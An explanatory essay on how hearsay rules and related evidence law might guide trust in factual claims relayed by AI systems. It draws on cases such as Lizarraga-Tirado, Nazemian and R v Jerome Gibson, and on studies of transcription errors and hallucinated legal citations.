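# What Hearsay Rules Suggest About Trusting Claims Relayed by AI

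## Why courts distrust second-hand statements and when they accept them

Hearsay is an out-of-court statement that a party offers in court to prove that the statement is true. American courts exclude hearsay by default because the person who made the statement is not there to answer questions about it, but they admit much of it through exceptions. Article VIII of the U.S. Courts' *Federal Rules of Evidence* (2024), a code that Congress first enacted in 1975, governs hearsay in the federal courts. A similar problem now arises when police officers, insurers, officials and other software act on factual claims that reach them through an AI system (AI-relayed claims), because nobody can put the system under oath.

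Suppose a detective investigating a van theft types his notes into a chatbot and asks who probably did it. The chatbot names Cole and gives a paragraph of reasons. At trial, the detective wants to tell the jury what the chatbot answered. Cole's lawyer can ask him what he typed and what appeared on the screen, but he doesn't know why the chatbot named Cole. If the jurors believe the answer, Cole may go to prison on an accusation that no one in the room can explain, but the jury loses useful evidence if the judge excludes an answer that was right.

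That case is invented, but something similar has happened at an earlier stage, the arrest. According to ID Tech's *Judge Lets Wrongful-Arrest Suit Over Face Recognition Match Proceed* (2026), police in Kentucky arrested Alain Vizcay Osorio in 2024 on suspicion of check fraud after a facial recognition match. Prosecutors dropped the charges once he showed that he had not been at the bank. Osorio sued the detective, who he alleges relied on the match alone, although the department's policy treats a match only as a lead. In November 2026 a federal judge let the suit go ahead. He ruled that the Constitution forbids arrests based on "nothing more than an uncorroborated conclusion by AI", meaning one that no independent evidence supports. The ruling concerns probable cause, the grounds police need for an arrest, and does not settle what a jury may hear. Facial recognition has played a part in over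 a dozen wrongful arrests in recent years, according to CBS News' *Florida man blames wrongful arrest on "error-prone" AI facial recognition*.

### What counts as hearsay

The U.S. Government Publishing Office's *Article VIII. Hearsay* (2013) gives the federal definition in three parts. A statement is anything a person says, writes or does intending to assert something (Rule 801(a)), and the declarant is the person who made the statement (Rule 801(b)). A statement is hearsay if the declarant made it outside their testimony in the current proceeding and a party offers it to prove that what it asserts is true (Rule 801(c)). Rule 802, as reproduced by Indiana University, bars hearsay unless a federal statute, the evidence rules themselves or other Supreme Court rules provide otherwise.

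Suppose Cole's neighbour told the detective, "I saw Cole drive the van away." If the detective repeats this at trial to prove that Cole drove the van away, it is hearsay. The neighbour is the declarant, the prosecution is the proponent (the side offering the evidence) and Cole is the opponent. If the neighbour had instead silently pointed at Cole's photograph, the detective's account of that would also be hearsay, because pointing someone out is an assertion.

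The drafters used a dispute between General Motors and one of its dealers, *Emich Motors*, as an example of statements that are not hearsay. The dealer contended that General Motors had revoked its franchise because the dealer would not finance sales through an affiliated finance company. General Motors replied that the real reason was customer complaints, and offered the customers' letters as evidence. The letters were not hearsay because they mattered as proof that customers had complained, whether or not the complaints were fair.

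Whether a statement is hearsay depends on why it is offered, so the same words can be hearsay for one use and not for another. If the defence accused the detective of picking on Cole for no reason, the prosecution could offer the neighbour's remark to show why the detective went to Cole's house. The chatbot's answer could be offered for the same limited purpose, but a problem arises if someone wants the jury to treat it as true.

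The definition also covers only statements made by a person, which a chatbot is not. According to a 2025 post on Pace University's law school blog, courts have generally treated machine output as non-hearsay for this reason, with breathalyzer readings and GPS data as the uncontroversial examples. The Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules (2026), the group of judges and lawyers that looks after the federal rules, took a similar view in a May report, calling the hearsay rule "likely to be inapplicable" to AI output. But the reasons for distrusting an absent speaker may apply to an AI system even where the rule does not.

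### The four dangers and the three safeguards

Anyone who accepts the neighbour's word second-hand is trusting several things at once. The drafters named perception, memory and narration. The Advisory Committee on Evidence's *Preliminary Note on Hearsay*, an early version of their note, presents these as questions about a witness. Did the witness perceive the event, and do so accurately and in full? Does the witness still remember it correctly, or has the witness's mind constructed something since? Did the witness use words in their ordinary sense?

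Each can go wrong even when the speaker is honest. The neighbour may have seen a man of Cole's build in bad light. By the time the detective called, she may have seen Cole's picture in the local paper and filled in the face from that. Her sentence doesn't make clear whether she means the night of the theft or some earlier day when Cole had borrowed the van. She may also be lying, perhaps because of an old quarrel about a fence. Lawyers often count insincerity as a fourth danger. The drafters thought it was an aspect of the other three, but it helps to treat it separately, because an honest witness can be badly wrong and the remedies for error and lying differ.

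Courts in the Anglo-American tradition try to draw out these faults by having witnesses testify under three conditions.

The first is the oath, which mainly encourages sincerity because a witness who lies under oath risks prosecution for perjury. The drafters conceded that the oath was perhaps less effective than it once was. The second is the witness's presence. Jurors can watch the witness's manner, and having to make the accusation in front of the accused may make lying harder. Neither safeguard does much about honest mistakes.

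Cross-examination, the third condition, can test for all four dangers. Cole's lawyer would ask the neighbour how far away she was standing, whether the street lamp worked, when she first gave Cole's name to anyone, which evening she meant, and how things stood about the fence. If the detective testifies in her place, the lawyer can't question the person who knows the answers, which is the basis of the hearsay objection. The lawyer can challenge the detective's own hearing, memory and honesty, but the detective can swear only that the neighbour made the statement. He doesn't know whether the street lamp worked.

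The rules have recently come to rely even more on cross-examination. In April 2026 the U.S. Supreme Court (2026) adopted an amendment to Rule 801(d)(1), effective December 1, 2026, that concerns witnesses whose earlier statements contradict their testimony. Previously, such a statement counted as non-hearsay only if the witness had made it under penalty of perjury, at an earlier proceeding or in a deposition. The amendment drops that condition and requires only that the witness testify and can be cross-examined about the earlier statement. The definitions in Rule 801(a) to (c) are unchanged.

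The drafters seemed unsure how well these safeguards work, writing of "the belief, or perhaps hope" that cross-examination exposes bad perception, memory and narration. They also held that hearsay differs in probative force from other testimony only because it lacks the three safeguards. A hearsay statement may be true, but the listener lacks the usual means of finding out. Someone reading a confident paragraph from a chatbot is in the same position, although a machine's errors only partly resemble a witness's.

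### Why the exceptions exist

Nobody, the drafters observed, argues for excluding all hearsay, and they gave two reasons.

One reason courts accept some second-hand statements is that the circumstances of a statement can make it trustworthy even when the three conditions are not met. Much of this evidence is better than a lot of testimony that meets all three. A nurse who writes down a patient's temperature at the bedside has no reason to invent it and no time to forget it. Two years later, under oath and cross-examined by a skilled lawyer, the same nurse may not remember the reading.

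Courts also accept hearsay out of need. Sometimes the choice is between imperfect evidence and none, and the drafters wrote that "only clear folly" would then dictate always doing without. If the only eyewitness to a shooting has died, cross-examination is impossible, and insisting on it only means that the court learns less.

Most exceptions rest on both reasons, to differing degrees. The business records exception covers records that an organisation makes routinely, close to the events, and relies on in its own work. A present sense impression describes an event while the speaker is perceiving it or immediately afterwards, with little time to forget or invent. If the declarant is unavailable, for example because they have died or refuse to testify, a judge can admit certain kinds of otherwise excluded statements, such as testimony from an earlier hearing. The residual exception lets a judge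 admit a statement that fits no listed category if it is trustworthy enough in the circumstances and more useful than anything else the proponent could reasonably obtain.

The first reason does not apply directly to AI. As the Pace University post points out, several exceptions rest on facts about human minds. For example, courts admit an "excited utterance" because shock leaves a speaker little chance to make something up, but software does not experience shock. Any argument that the circumstances make an AI output trustworthy therefore has to rely on circumstances that affect software's reliability. Need can also look different with AI. The detective may feel that he needs the chatbot's answer, but if the name came from the neighbour, he could call the neighbour instead.

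The drafting committee recorded complaints that a general ban on hearsay with a long list of exceptions was bulky, complex, and poor at separating good hearsay from bad. It considered two replacements. The first was to abolish the rule, roughly what Massachusetts in 1898 and England in 1938 had moved towards in civil cases. This would have admitted the statements of absent declarants with no assurance of credibility, and the committee was not convinced. The second was to have judges weigh each piece of hearsay on its merits, with advance notice to the other side and freedom for the judge to comment on its worth. The committee rejected this mainly because it would give judges too much discretion and make rulings hard to predict.

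Those objections concern trials, where lawyers have to prepare a case months ahead around what the judge will allow. They have less force for a benefits officer or a fraud team deciding whether to act on an AI-relayed claim. For them, the rejected proposal may be the better model, and the traditional exceptions can supply reasons for trusting a statement.

In criminal cases, the Sixth Amendment also gives the accused a right to confront the witnesses against them. This right overlaps with the hearsay rule but isn't identical to it, so the Constitution can still bar a statement that fits a hearsay exception.

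### Four questions that are easy to run together

"Can we rely on this?" is really several questions. Take a printout of the detective's session with the chatbot.

Authentication concerns whether the printout is what the prosecution says it is, the output of that chatbot on that day in answer to those notes. Rule 901(a) sets a low bar, requiring only evidence sufficient to support a finding that the item is genuine. A genuine printout can still contain a false accusation. Rule 902(13) lets a party authenticate computer output with a certificate instead of a live witness, but the Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules stresses that the certificate does not show that the output is reliable.

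Hearsay is a person's out-of-court statement offered to prove that what the person said is true. If a chatbot's paragraph repeats what a neighbour said out of court, and the prosecution wants the jury to take the neighbour's statement as true, a printout of that paragraph contains hearsay even if the printout is genuine.

Rule 702 governs opinions that depend on specialised knowledge. The party offering the opinion must show that, more likely than not, it will help the jury, rests on sufficient facts or data, comes from reliable principles and methods, and applies them reliably to the case. The Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules thinks that worries about AI output belong mostly under this rule. But Rule 702 is written for expert witnesses, and it does not clearly apply when the only witness is someone who "pressed the button" and has no idea how the system works. The committee is studying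 a draft rule to cover that gap.

The judge decides these three questions, which all concern admissibility, or whether the jury may consider the evidence at all. The trier of fact (the jury, or the judge where there is no jury) then decides the weight of the admitted evidence, or how much it counts. A judge may admit evidence that is nearly worthless and exclude evidence that is true. The drafters of the hearsay rules kept admissibility and weight separate, quoting the view that it would be "altogether atypical, extraordinary" for a judge to exclude evidence simply because he did not believe it.

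AI output makes this division of labour harder to maintain. When a human expert testifies, jurors can see how the opinion stands up to questioning and discount it if necessary. An opponent must challenge a machine's conclusion with error studies, contradictions and rival experts, which the Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules expects to be harder than questioning a human expert. Outside court, the same official usually decides both whether to consider an AI-relayed claim and how far to believe it, and has generally read the claim by then.

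### What part the AI played

These systems are mostly large language models, which are trained on large amounts of text and produce text in response to an instruction, called a prompt. The detective's chatbot is one. An agent is an AI system, usually built around such a model, that can also take actions such as searching a database, writing files or sending messages. In an agent pipeline, several agents work in sequence. One might search court records, the next summarise the results and a third draft a recommendation for a caseworker. Each time an agent passes on its output is a handoff, so the caseworker may be reading a sentence three handoffs away from any record.

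What matters most for the hearsay comparison is the part that the AI played in producing a claim, and there are three main possibilities.

The AI may have passed on a person's words by transcribing, translating, summarising or polishing them. That person is still the declarant, so the usual questions about them remain, along with whether the AI relayed their words accurately. Police reports raise this problem. A federal judge remarked in a footnote that immigration agents' use of ChatGPT for use-of-force reports might explain the reports' inaccuracy, and body camera video showed one agent asking the chatbot for help (Lauer, 2025, *ICE agents using AI ‘may explain the inaccuracy of these reports’*). In November 2026 an Arizona judge released a drunk-driving suspect after learning that the arresting officer had used AI in the report, though the case could return, according to ABC News' *DUI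 suspect released after officer used AI in arrest report* (2026). Rick Smith, the chief executive of Axon, which makes report-drafting software for police, told a reporter for a story in The Independent that prosecutors never want an officer on the stand to disown a report because the AI wrote it.

The AI may instead have recorded an event, turning sound, images or sensor readings into a description. The central claim may then have no human declarant, and the doubt is whether the description matches what happened. Axios' *How AI turned a Utah police officer into a frog* (2026) describes a police report, drafted by an AI program in Heber City, Utah, in which an officer turned into a frog. The officer's body camera had picked up the dialogue of *The Princess and the Frog*, which was playing in the background. That error was harmless because no one could believe it, but a misheard street name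 would have seemed plausible.

The third possibility is that the AI has produced a conclusion of its own, like the face match in Osorio's case. A report on wind conditions that an insurer put forward in *Malia LLC v. State Farm* was also at least partly a conclusion of this kind. A system had generated it from storm models, radar data and artificial intelligence. According to internetcases' *Can generative AI turn hearsay into admissible evidence?*, the policyholder objected to the report as hearsay. It is useful to ask about the method and error rates behind such a conclusion, much as one would with an expert's.

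In January 2025, Cleveland judge Richard McMonagle compared a match from Clearview AI's facial recognition software to a tip from an anonymous informant, which cannot establish probable cause alone, as Biometric Update's *Judge throws out Clearview facial recognition match in US murder case* reported. That September, an appeals court reversed his suppression order, according to ACLU of Ohio's *State v. Tolbert (amicus)*, so the analogy is only suggestive.

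A single tool can serve in more than one of these roles. At the May 2026 meeting of the Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules, the federal defender Nicole Owens cited Cellebrite, software that police use to extract data from phones. She argued that an extraction that only copies the phone's contents may need no expert to explain it. But when the extracted data is fed into an AI tool that looks for patterns or infers relationships, the result is an opinion that calls for a different analysis.

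The detective's chatbot is harder to classify, because its answer looks the same whether it relayed a claim or produced one. If his notes included the neighbour's accusation, the chatbot may have done little more than reword it. If they held only times, places and a list of former employees, the system inferred the name itself. Cole's lawyer would need to see the notes to know which objection to make.

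## Splitting an AI-relayed claim into its separate statements

A single sentence from a chatbot can combine statements from several sources, so it helps to separate them before deciding whether to trust the claim. For each statement, or layer, the decision-maker notes who or what made it, what that source relied on, and whether the AI passed the statement on, changed it or added it.

Suppose the detective's notes contain the neighbour's remark, "I saw Cole drive the van away," with no date. The chatbot answers, "A neighbour saw Cole drive the van away on the night of the theft, and he still had a key." The sighting came from the neighbour, through the notes. The chatbot added the date, although the neighbour may have meant an earlier evening. It also added the key, which appears nowhere in the notes. The detective can ask the neighbour about the sighting and the date. He has nobody to ask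 about the key, so he should ignore that claim unless he finds other evidence for it.

### Rule 805 and hearsay within hearsay

Under Rule 805 of the Federal Rules of Evidence, a court can admit hearsay that contains other hearsay only if each layer fits an exception to the hearsay rule.

Suppose the neighbour texted her sister while standing at the window: "Cole is driving the van off right now." A week later, the sister described the text in an email to the detective. The text might qualify as a present sense impression, because the neighbour wrote it as she watched. The email is a separate statement by the sister, which the prosecution would offer to prove that the neighbour sent the text. A week-old recollection in an email to the police fits no obvious exception, so the email is inadmissible even if the text qualifies.

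Splitting the chain also shows the prosecution which link to fix. If the sister comes to court with her phone and testifies that the text came from the neighbour, the prosecution no longer needs the email. An official outside court can reason the same way, because a reliable original source does not make up for a careless retelling.

Rule 805 deals with layers of hearsay, and hearsay requires a human declarant, so read literally, the rule doesn't count a chatbot's rewording of the sister's email as a layer. Lawyers disagree about whether an AI should count as a declarant, but someone looking for errors can still list the AI's step, because any rewording can introduce an error and errors can build up over many handoffs.

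### Where machine output ends and human assertion begins

American courts had to separate machine output from human statements well before chatbots. In 2003, Border Patrol agents arrested a man on a dark night near the Mexican border. He said that he was still in Mexico and that the agents must have crossed by mistake. One agent, Garcia, testified that she had recorded the coordinates of the arrest on a handheld GPS. The government then showed the jury a Google Earth satellite image with a digital "tack", labelled with those coordinates, clearly north of the border. No witness explained how the tack had got there.

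In *United States v. Paciano Lizarraga-Tirado*, Judge Kozinski (2015) held for the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, that whether a tack on a Google Earth map was hearsay depended on who or what had placed it. If a user had placed the tack by hand and typed a label, it would be "classic hearsay", like an X on a paper map marked "hidden treasure". If a user had typed only the coordinates and the program had placed the tack, there was no hearsay, because no person had asserted that the tack was in the right place. The judges typed the coordinates into Google Earth themselves, got an identical tack, and concluded that the program had placed it.

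That ruling covered only one layer, since the coordinates themselves came from Agent Garcia, and the defence lawyer cross-examined her about whether she had recorded them accurately. Kozinski added that a machine might malfunction or be tampered with, but he treated those as authentication issues, on which the proponent has to show that the machine is reliable and the data fed into it accurate. The defendant had objected only on hearsay grounds, so the government never had to show either.

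The judges' experiment is worth copying, but it is less conclusive with a chatbot. The same coordinates always belong at the same spot on the map, whereas a chatbot can answer the same prompt differently each time, and its developer may have replaced the model in the meantime. Getting the same answer again is also weak evidence that the answer is true, because a model can repeat an error.

In *United States v. Washington*, police stopped Dwonne Washington in 2004 after he drove at about 30 miles an hour on a parkway with a limit of 55. Three laboratory technicians ran his blood through a gas chromatograph, an instrument that separates and measures the chemicals in a sample, and it printed some 20 pages of data. The laboratory's director, Barry Levine, had not seen the blood or run the tests, but he read the data and testified that the blood contained alcohol and the drug PCP. Washington argued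 that the results were really the technicians' statements and that he had a right to question the technicians.

In *United States v. Washington* (2007), Judge Niemeyer, writing for the majority of a Fourth Circuit panel, rejected the argument that the test results were the technicians' statements. No technician had looked at the blood and concluded that it contained PCP. In court, the technicians could only have pointed to the same printout that Levine had. Judge Michael dissented, arguing that the technicians' "assistance and input" made the results their statements. In his view, output falls outside the hearsay rule only when a computer produces it with no human help, as when a fax machine stamps the time on a page.

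The two tests give very different results for a chatbot. Under the dissent's test, nearly all chatbot output would count as human statements, including conclusions that no human had reached, because every answer follows a prompt that someone wrote or set up. The majority's reply to the dissent is more useful. Niemeyer pointed out that a typewriter or telephone transmits what its operator asserts, whereas the chromatograph derived its data from the blood, whatever the operator thought. A chatbot is closer to the typewriter when it tidies up the detective's notes, although a typewriter doesn't change the wording, and closer to the chromatograph when it infers from a list of former employees that Cole is the thief.

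Even then, the comparison is limited. The opinion treated reliability as a matter of authentication for machine data that come mainly from "well-accepted scientific or mathematical techniques", and a chatbot's guess about a thief is not that kind of data. Prosecutors also can't rely on *Washington* to use printouts as a way of shielding people's statements from cross-examination. CaseMine's *Surrogate Forensic Testimony and Harmless Confrontation Clause Error* cites the Supreme Court's *Smith v. Arizona* (2024) as a bar on using a substitute expert to relay an absent analyst's records. If the chain includes a technician's own notes, they need to be listed as a human layer.

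In July 2025, a federal court in Tennessee applied the machine-data cases to AI in *Malia LLC v. State Farm*. It held that the insurer's wind report was not hearsay because it contained raw data generated by a machine or algorithm, and it cited an earlier case about fax logs. The comparison seems a stretch, because a fax log lists transmissions that the system itself handled. A wind report reconstructs a storm from other material, which here included "real-world observations" that may have come from people.

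A court can also admit the same kind of document on a different ground. In the Western District of Wisconsin's *Beer, Larry et al v. The Travelers Home and Marine Insurance Company* (2020), the insurer used a vendor's report to investigate hail claims. The judge found at least a basis for admitting the report under the business records exception, which an insurer needs only if the report is hearsay.

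The trial lawyer Marshall R. Cole (2026) notes in *AI-generated evidence in California courts* that, oddly, under the machine cases, the more autonomous an AI is, the more easily its output avoids a hearsay objection. A party might then try to get a human statement past that objection by running it through a chatbot. internetcases doubts this would work. If someone types factual claims into a prompt and gets them back in better prose, a court could well treat the result as that person's statement.

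In English criminal proceedings, section 129 of the *Criminal Justice Act 2003* applies when a representation of fact was not made by a person but depends for its accuracy on information a person supplied, "directly or indirectly". A court cannot admit the representation as evidence of the fact unless someone proves that the information was accurate. The section does not affect the presumption that a mechanical device was properly set or calibrated.

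Under section 129, a prosecutor who wanted to use the Google Earth image would have to prove that the coordinates were right. One who wanted to use the chatbot's rewording of the neighbour's accusation would have to prove the accusation itself, and the rewording would then add little. The section is less helpful with changes made between input and output. If the detective's notes are accurate but the chatbot adds a key, proving the notes accurate does not support the claim about the key. The section also leaves unclear what counts as information supplied "indirectly". People wrote most of the text on which language models train, and if that text counts, a prosecutor could hardly ever prove all of it accurate.

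### When an interpreter counts as a conduit

Interpreters are the closest human parallel to an AI that passes on someone's words. In *United States v. Nazemian* (1991), an agent testified about what the defendant had said through an interpreter, who did not testify. The Ninth Circuit asked whether the interpreter had acted as a mere "language conduit". If so, the court attributes the translated words to the original speaker and does not treat the translation as a separate statement by the interpreter. The speaker in that case was the defendant, and a party's own statement is not hearsay when the other side offers it against them.

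The District Court of the Virgin Islands' *United States v. Saldana-Sanchez* (2023) sets out the four factors that courts take from *Nazemian*:

- which side supplied the interpreter
- whether the interpreter had any motive to mislead or distort
- the interpreter's qualifications and language skill
- whether what people did afterwards was consistent with the translation

Courts often treat an interpreter as a conduit for the speaker's words. Judge Hall, writing for the Fifth Circuit, repeated the rule that an interpreter does not add a level of hearsay except "in unusual circumstances". The Ninth Circuit has even accepted a drug agent's account of a deal that one of the conspirators had translated, as Judge Alarcon (1994) explained in *United States v. Garcia*.

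Other courts count the interpreter separately. In *United States v. Charles* (2013), a customs officer testified to what an interpreter had told him in English about a defendant's answers in Creole. The Eleventh Circuit treated the defendant and the interpreter as separate declarants and held that the defendant had a right to confront the interpreter. Her conviction stood because no earlier precedent had made the error plain. The Kansas Supreme Court, applying state law, also requires judges to consider the original words and the interpretation separately, because words in different languages do not always correspond one to one. In the University of Chicago Law Review, Ross gives the example of a driver who confesses through an interpreter that he knew his vehicle was "loaded". He may have meant drugs or a full tank of petrol, and only the interpreter could say which meaning the original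 word suggested.

The factors carry over to AI translation fairly well. If the police supplied the interpreter, that counts slightly against them, and it counts more if the interpreter helped steer the interview. Likewise, it matters who chose the AI tool and whether it only translated or also asked follow-up questions. Software has no motive to mislead, but the person who writes the prompt may have one, so the prompt is the place to look for bias.

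To assess skill, the decision-maker needs error rates for the language and kind of text in question. In *Saldana-Sanchez*, the government described its interpreter's employer as a large multinational company, and the otherwise sympathetic judge warned that she might need to hear more. A well-known AI vendor's name is no better evidence of accuracy. The difficulty of the translation also matters. The judge thought that questions such as where the defendant was born left little room for interpretation, but a word like "loaded" leaves more.

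Later conduct can sometimes help show whether an AI relayed a statement accurately. If an AI translates an order as "40 chairs" and the supplier then ships 40 chairs, the shipment is some evidence that the translation was right.

The most practical idea comes from the Ninth Circuit's *United States of America v. Servillana Soriano* (2024). Officers interviewed Soriano through translators and had them read the written statement back to her line by line. The officers planted mistakes in the statement, and she corrected every one. An interpreter could in principle read back something other than what was on the page, but Soriano could correct a planted mistake only if the translators had conveyed it to her and then conveyed her correction. An office that uses AI translation could run the same check if the speaker is still available, ideally using a different tool for the read-back.

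Summaries are harder to treat as conduits. An interpreter is supposed to translate everything, but a summariser must choose what to leave out, and dropping a condition such as "if the repairs are done by Friday" can reverse a sentence's practical meaning. It seems safer to list every AI summary as a new statement and check the original for any detail that matters.

### The victim statement in R v Jerome Gibson

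The prompt was the problem in *R v Jerome Gibson*, which the Court of Appeal of England and Wales decided on September 22, 2026. Gibson had pleaded guilty to inflicting grievous bodily harm, threatening someone with a bladed article and two offences of damaging property, and received 44 months in prison. When he sought permission to appeal, one of his complaints was that the prosecution had relied on a victim personal statement that a police officer had used AI to prepare. This kind of statement describes to the sentencing judge how a crime affected the victim.

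Dolan and Hill (2026) recount in *AI-generated statements condemned by the Court of Appeal* that the officer had uploaded the transcript of the victim's interview to Microsoft Copilot. He asked for "the most impactful victim personal statement possible", focused on the knife offence but also covering the abuse as a whole. He wanted it to meet the higher harm category and quoted from the sentencing guideline. He told Copilot that the goal was "to achieve the highest sentence" and to make a judge weep.

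The resulting statement drew on what the victim had told the police, but the Court of Appeal thought it read very much like advocacy. The sentencing judge had apparently noticed this too. He relied on it for only two points, that Gibson had worn a balaclava and that the victim had feared he meant to kill her. She had described both in her interview. The Court was satisfied that Copilot had not invented them and that the statement had not increased the sentence, so this ground of appeal failed.

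The Court nevertheless called the officer's conduct "deplorable" and said that nobody should ever rely on a statement prepared in this way in a criminal case. It could still uphold the sentence because the two facts rested on the interview and would have been available without Copilot. The outcome might have been different if the transcript had not survived, because the judge could not have separated the victim's fear from whatever Copilot had done to make it more moving. The officer has since left frontline duties and is under investigation over this and other cases.

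Dolan and Hill argue that the fault lay with the officer for corrupting the evidence, and that AI was merely the tool. They note that police officers properly write statements for witnesses, often after a telephone call, and read them back. The witness must then adopt the statement as true and sign it. This reading is reasonable, since a human ghostwriter given the same instructions might have produced something similar. It also suggests that a signature is a limited safeguard, because a victim can easily spot an invented balaclava in a draft but may find it harder to say whether a more dramatic account of her fear is still her own.

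AI can also introduce false claims without anyone asking for a slant. Police Professional's *Why police have been told to pause their use of AI* gives the example of West Midlands Police, which used Copilot-generated information in material about a proposed ban on Maccabi Tel Aviv football supporters. Police forces in England and Wales have since been told to pause some uses of generative AI, including preparing court statements.

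### Tracing the word "approved"

Suppose a supplier emails a company: "I attach invoice 4471 for £8,200. Dana in your marketing team has been through the figures and was happy with them. When can we expect payment?" An AI agent summarises the email: "Supplier has sent invoice 4471 (£8,200) and requests payment. Marketing has confirmed the figures." A second agent reads the summary, prepares the day's payment list and tells a clerk: "The invoice is approved."

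The clerk sees only the last sentence. To check it, she works backwards, looking for where each part of the claim first appears.

| Layer | Statement | Source | What the AI did |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Dana was happy with the figures | Dana, in words that only the supplier reports | Nothing |
| 2 | Dana told the supplier so, or gave that impression | The supplier, who wants payment | Nothing |
| 3 | "Marketing has confirmed the figures" | First agent, from the email | Changed it: Dana became "Marketing", "was happy with" became "confirmed", and the supplier vanished as the source |
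| 4 | "The invoice is approved" | Second agent, from the summary | Added the approval |

The second agent introduced the word "approved". Neither Dana nor the supplier had used it, and checking figures is different from authorising a payment. But the first agent made that mistake easier by writing "Marketing has confirmed the figures", which looks like an internal decision, whereas the original sentence was clearly a supplier's account of a conversation. If the clerk compared only the last two texts, she would find the second agent's error but miss that the company had heard nothing from its own staff.

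Before blaming the second agent, she should check what else it could read. If it had access to the purchasing system and found a manager's sign-off there, "approved" would have a separate source, and the email would hardly matter. A relayed claim can draw on more than one source, and a list of statements based on the email alone would miss the sign-off.

If the supplier had written "Dana approved it", both agents might have relayed that accurately, but the claim would still depend on a statement from someone who wants to be paid. The clerk would have no software fault to fix. She would need to ask Dana what Dana had said, then check whether Dana is authorised to approve an £8,200 invoice.

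## Checking what could have gone wrong at each step

After splitting a claim into layers, the decision-maker can ask how each layer might be wrong. For the human layers, the four hearsay dangers lead to questions about what the neighbour saw, what she remembered, what she meant and whether she was honest. The AI's layers need similar questions, although software has no eyesight or personal grudges.

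### Roth's case for testing machines like witnesses

In *Machine Testimony* (2017), Berkeley law professor Andrea Roth argued that some machine evidence, like testimony, depends on the credibility of its source. Jurors can look at a bloodstained knife and draw their own conclusions, but when a breath-testing machine prints an alcohol level, they have to rely on a process they cannot see. Roth used the Google Earth case to show how courts blur this difference, since the judges had treated the digital tack much like a physical object.

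She excluded programs such as email, which only carry a user's words, because any doubt about the truth of those words concerns the user. But she noted that the distinction is less clear for automatic transcription, which can be very inaccurate when the speaker has a heavy accent. So a tool that seems only to pass on words may also need testing.

Roth disagreed with some litigants' argument that a machine's output is really its programmer's statement. She argued that a programmer who designs a machine to report events has not witnessed those events, and often cannot predict what complex software will do. She also rejected the objection that machines have no credibility to test because they don't think. In her view, the law tests credibility to reach accurate decisions, and a false output can mislead a jury whether or not anyone meant it to.

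Roth called the risks "black box dangers". One is falsehood by design, as when Volkswagen engineers programmed diesel cars to report misleading emissions during pollution tests. Another is inarticulateness, where the analysis is sound but the output leads people to a wrong conclusion. If a program reports that a disease "most likely" killed someone, jurors can't tell whether that means 55% or 95%. The last is analytical error, such as a coding mistake that makes DNA software miscalculate a match.

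These dangers can arise at several stages. Programmers in Colorado, California and Texas made design errors when they mistranslated the eligibility rules for public benefits into code. A police database that still lists a resolved warrant contains a bad input. An officer who runs a breath test too soon after the suspect vomits makes an operating error, because the machine may pick up alcohol left in the mouth. Machines also wear out and malfunction.

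For the detective's chatbot, the design includes the training data and the developer's choices. The input is whatever the detective typed, and the operation includes how many times he asked before he got a name. There is a different person to question about each stage.

Roth wrote that machines do not suffer memory loss, which is fair for a breathalyser. But language models have a similar problem, so all four traditional dangers are worth going through.

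### Perception: misheard input

Harrington, Wormald and Buckley (2026), in *A linguistic evaluation of transcription errors*, tested CrisperWhisper, a version of OpenAI's widely used speech recogniser Whisper, on 13 young British men with Bradford or Leicester accents. The recording conditions were good, with a quiet room, a microphone worn at the neck and one speaker at a time. The researchers corrected its transcripts by hand and counted 1,341 errors, about 10% of the content.

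Most of the errors were substitutions, in which the software replaced the speaker's words with others. The researchers judged that 88.5% of these changed the meaning, though not always in a way that mattered. About half made no sense in context, so a reader could spot them. The more dangerous ones, 26.5% of the substitutions, changed the meaning but made sense and sounded like the original. They occurred roughly three times a minute. In one transcript, "I did look at that" became "I didn't look at that".

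The software also supplied words for 57 of the 69 passages that the researchers could not make out. It left out 11 seconds of speech elsewhere.

A human check catches only some of these errors. The researchers have extensive phonetic training, yet they missed several errors in their early rounds of correction. They suspect that reading the transcript influenced what they heard. An official verifying an important sentence should therefore listen to the recording before reading the transcript.

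Some recognisers also produce text when nobody has spoken. *Reducing Hallucinated Transcripts in Whisper via Hallucination Space Projection* (2026) cites an earlier finding that Whisper large-v3 produced text for 40.3% of recordings that contained no speech. *Whisper-Aware LLM* (2026) reports that, in tests on noise, Qwen3-ASR and Seed-ASR each produced text for about 25% of the files, and Funasr-ASR for 29%. A model trained to detect uncertain signals produced text for only 4.5%, so developers can reduce the problem by training for it.

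According to Harrington and colleagues, the best speech recognition systems now get about 4.4% of words wrong on standard tests, down from 20% to 30% in 2005. But the standard measure counts a wrongly inserted "not" the same as a missing "the", and police recordings are rarely as clean as test recordings. *Towards AI-Driven Policing* (2025) found that accuracy dropped on chaotic body-camera footage, and its researchers added human correction. A vendor's average accuracy is weak evidence that the software transcribed a particular street name correctly.

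### Memory: facts lost or misremembered

A language model uses two sources of information. One is the working text, meaning the prompt, any attached documents and the conversation so far. The other is what the model learned in training, which it reconstructs instead of looking up. *Large Legal Fictions* (Dahl, Magesh and colleagues, 2024) similarly distinguishes answers that conflict with the prompt from answers that conflict with facts about the world.

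Case citations are a convenient test of what a model recalls from training, because a case either exists or doesn't. In *Who Checks the Citations?*, Liu, Stammbach and Henderson (2026) gave eight generations of ChatGPT models the same 92 requests for legal documents and checked the roughly 8,000 citations they returned. About 25% were false for the early GPT-3.5 models. The rate fell to 1.23% for GPT-4o models from mid-2024, then rose to 6.57% for GPT-5.1. The researchers counted a citation as false only if the case did not exist or its name did not match the reference, so the full rate of bad citations was probably higher.

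A company's newer model is not always more accurate than its older one. *How LLMs Cite and Why It Matters* (2026) measured how often small models invented academic references. OpenAI's rate fell from 45.3% with GPT-4o-mini to 11.4% with GPT-5-mini, while Anthropic's rose from 48.8% with Claude Haiku 3.5 to 56.8% with Claude Haiku 4.5.

Larger models have become clearly better at recalling facts. Claude Mythos Preview, a more capable Anthropic model, correctly answered 70.2% of the questions on the SimpleQA Verified test, according to *Honesty & Hallucinations*, a summary of the company's results. The best earlier Anthropic model scored about 46%. But a caseworker still couldn't accept a fact based only on the model's recall.

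Giving a model the relevant documents helps, but it can still misreport them. *Commit or Abstain?* (Demir, 2026) cites an evaluation in which commercial legal research tools gave hallucinated answers to between 17% and 33% of queries, even though they retrieve documents before answering. The paper also cites a public tracker of 2,203 court matters involving AI hallucinations, including 933 in which someone had cited a real authority for a proposition it does not support. Someone therefore has to read the cited passage as well as confirm that the source exists.

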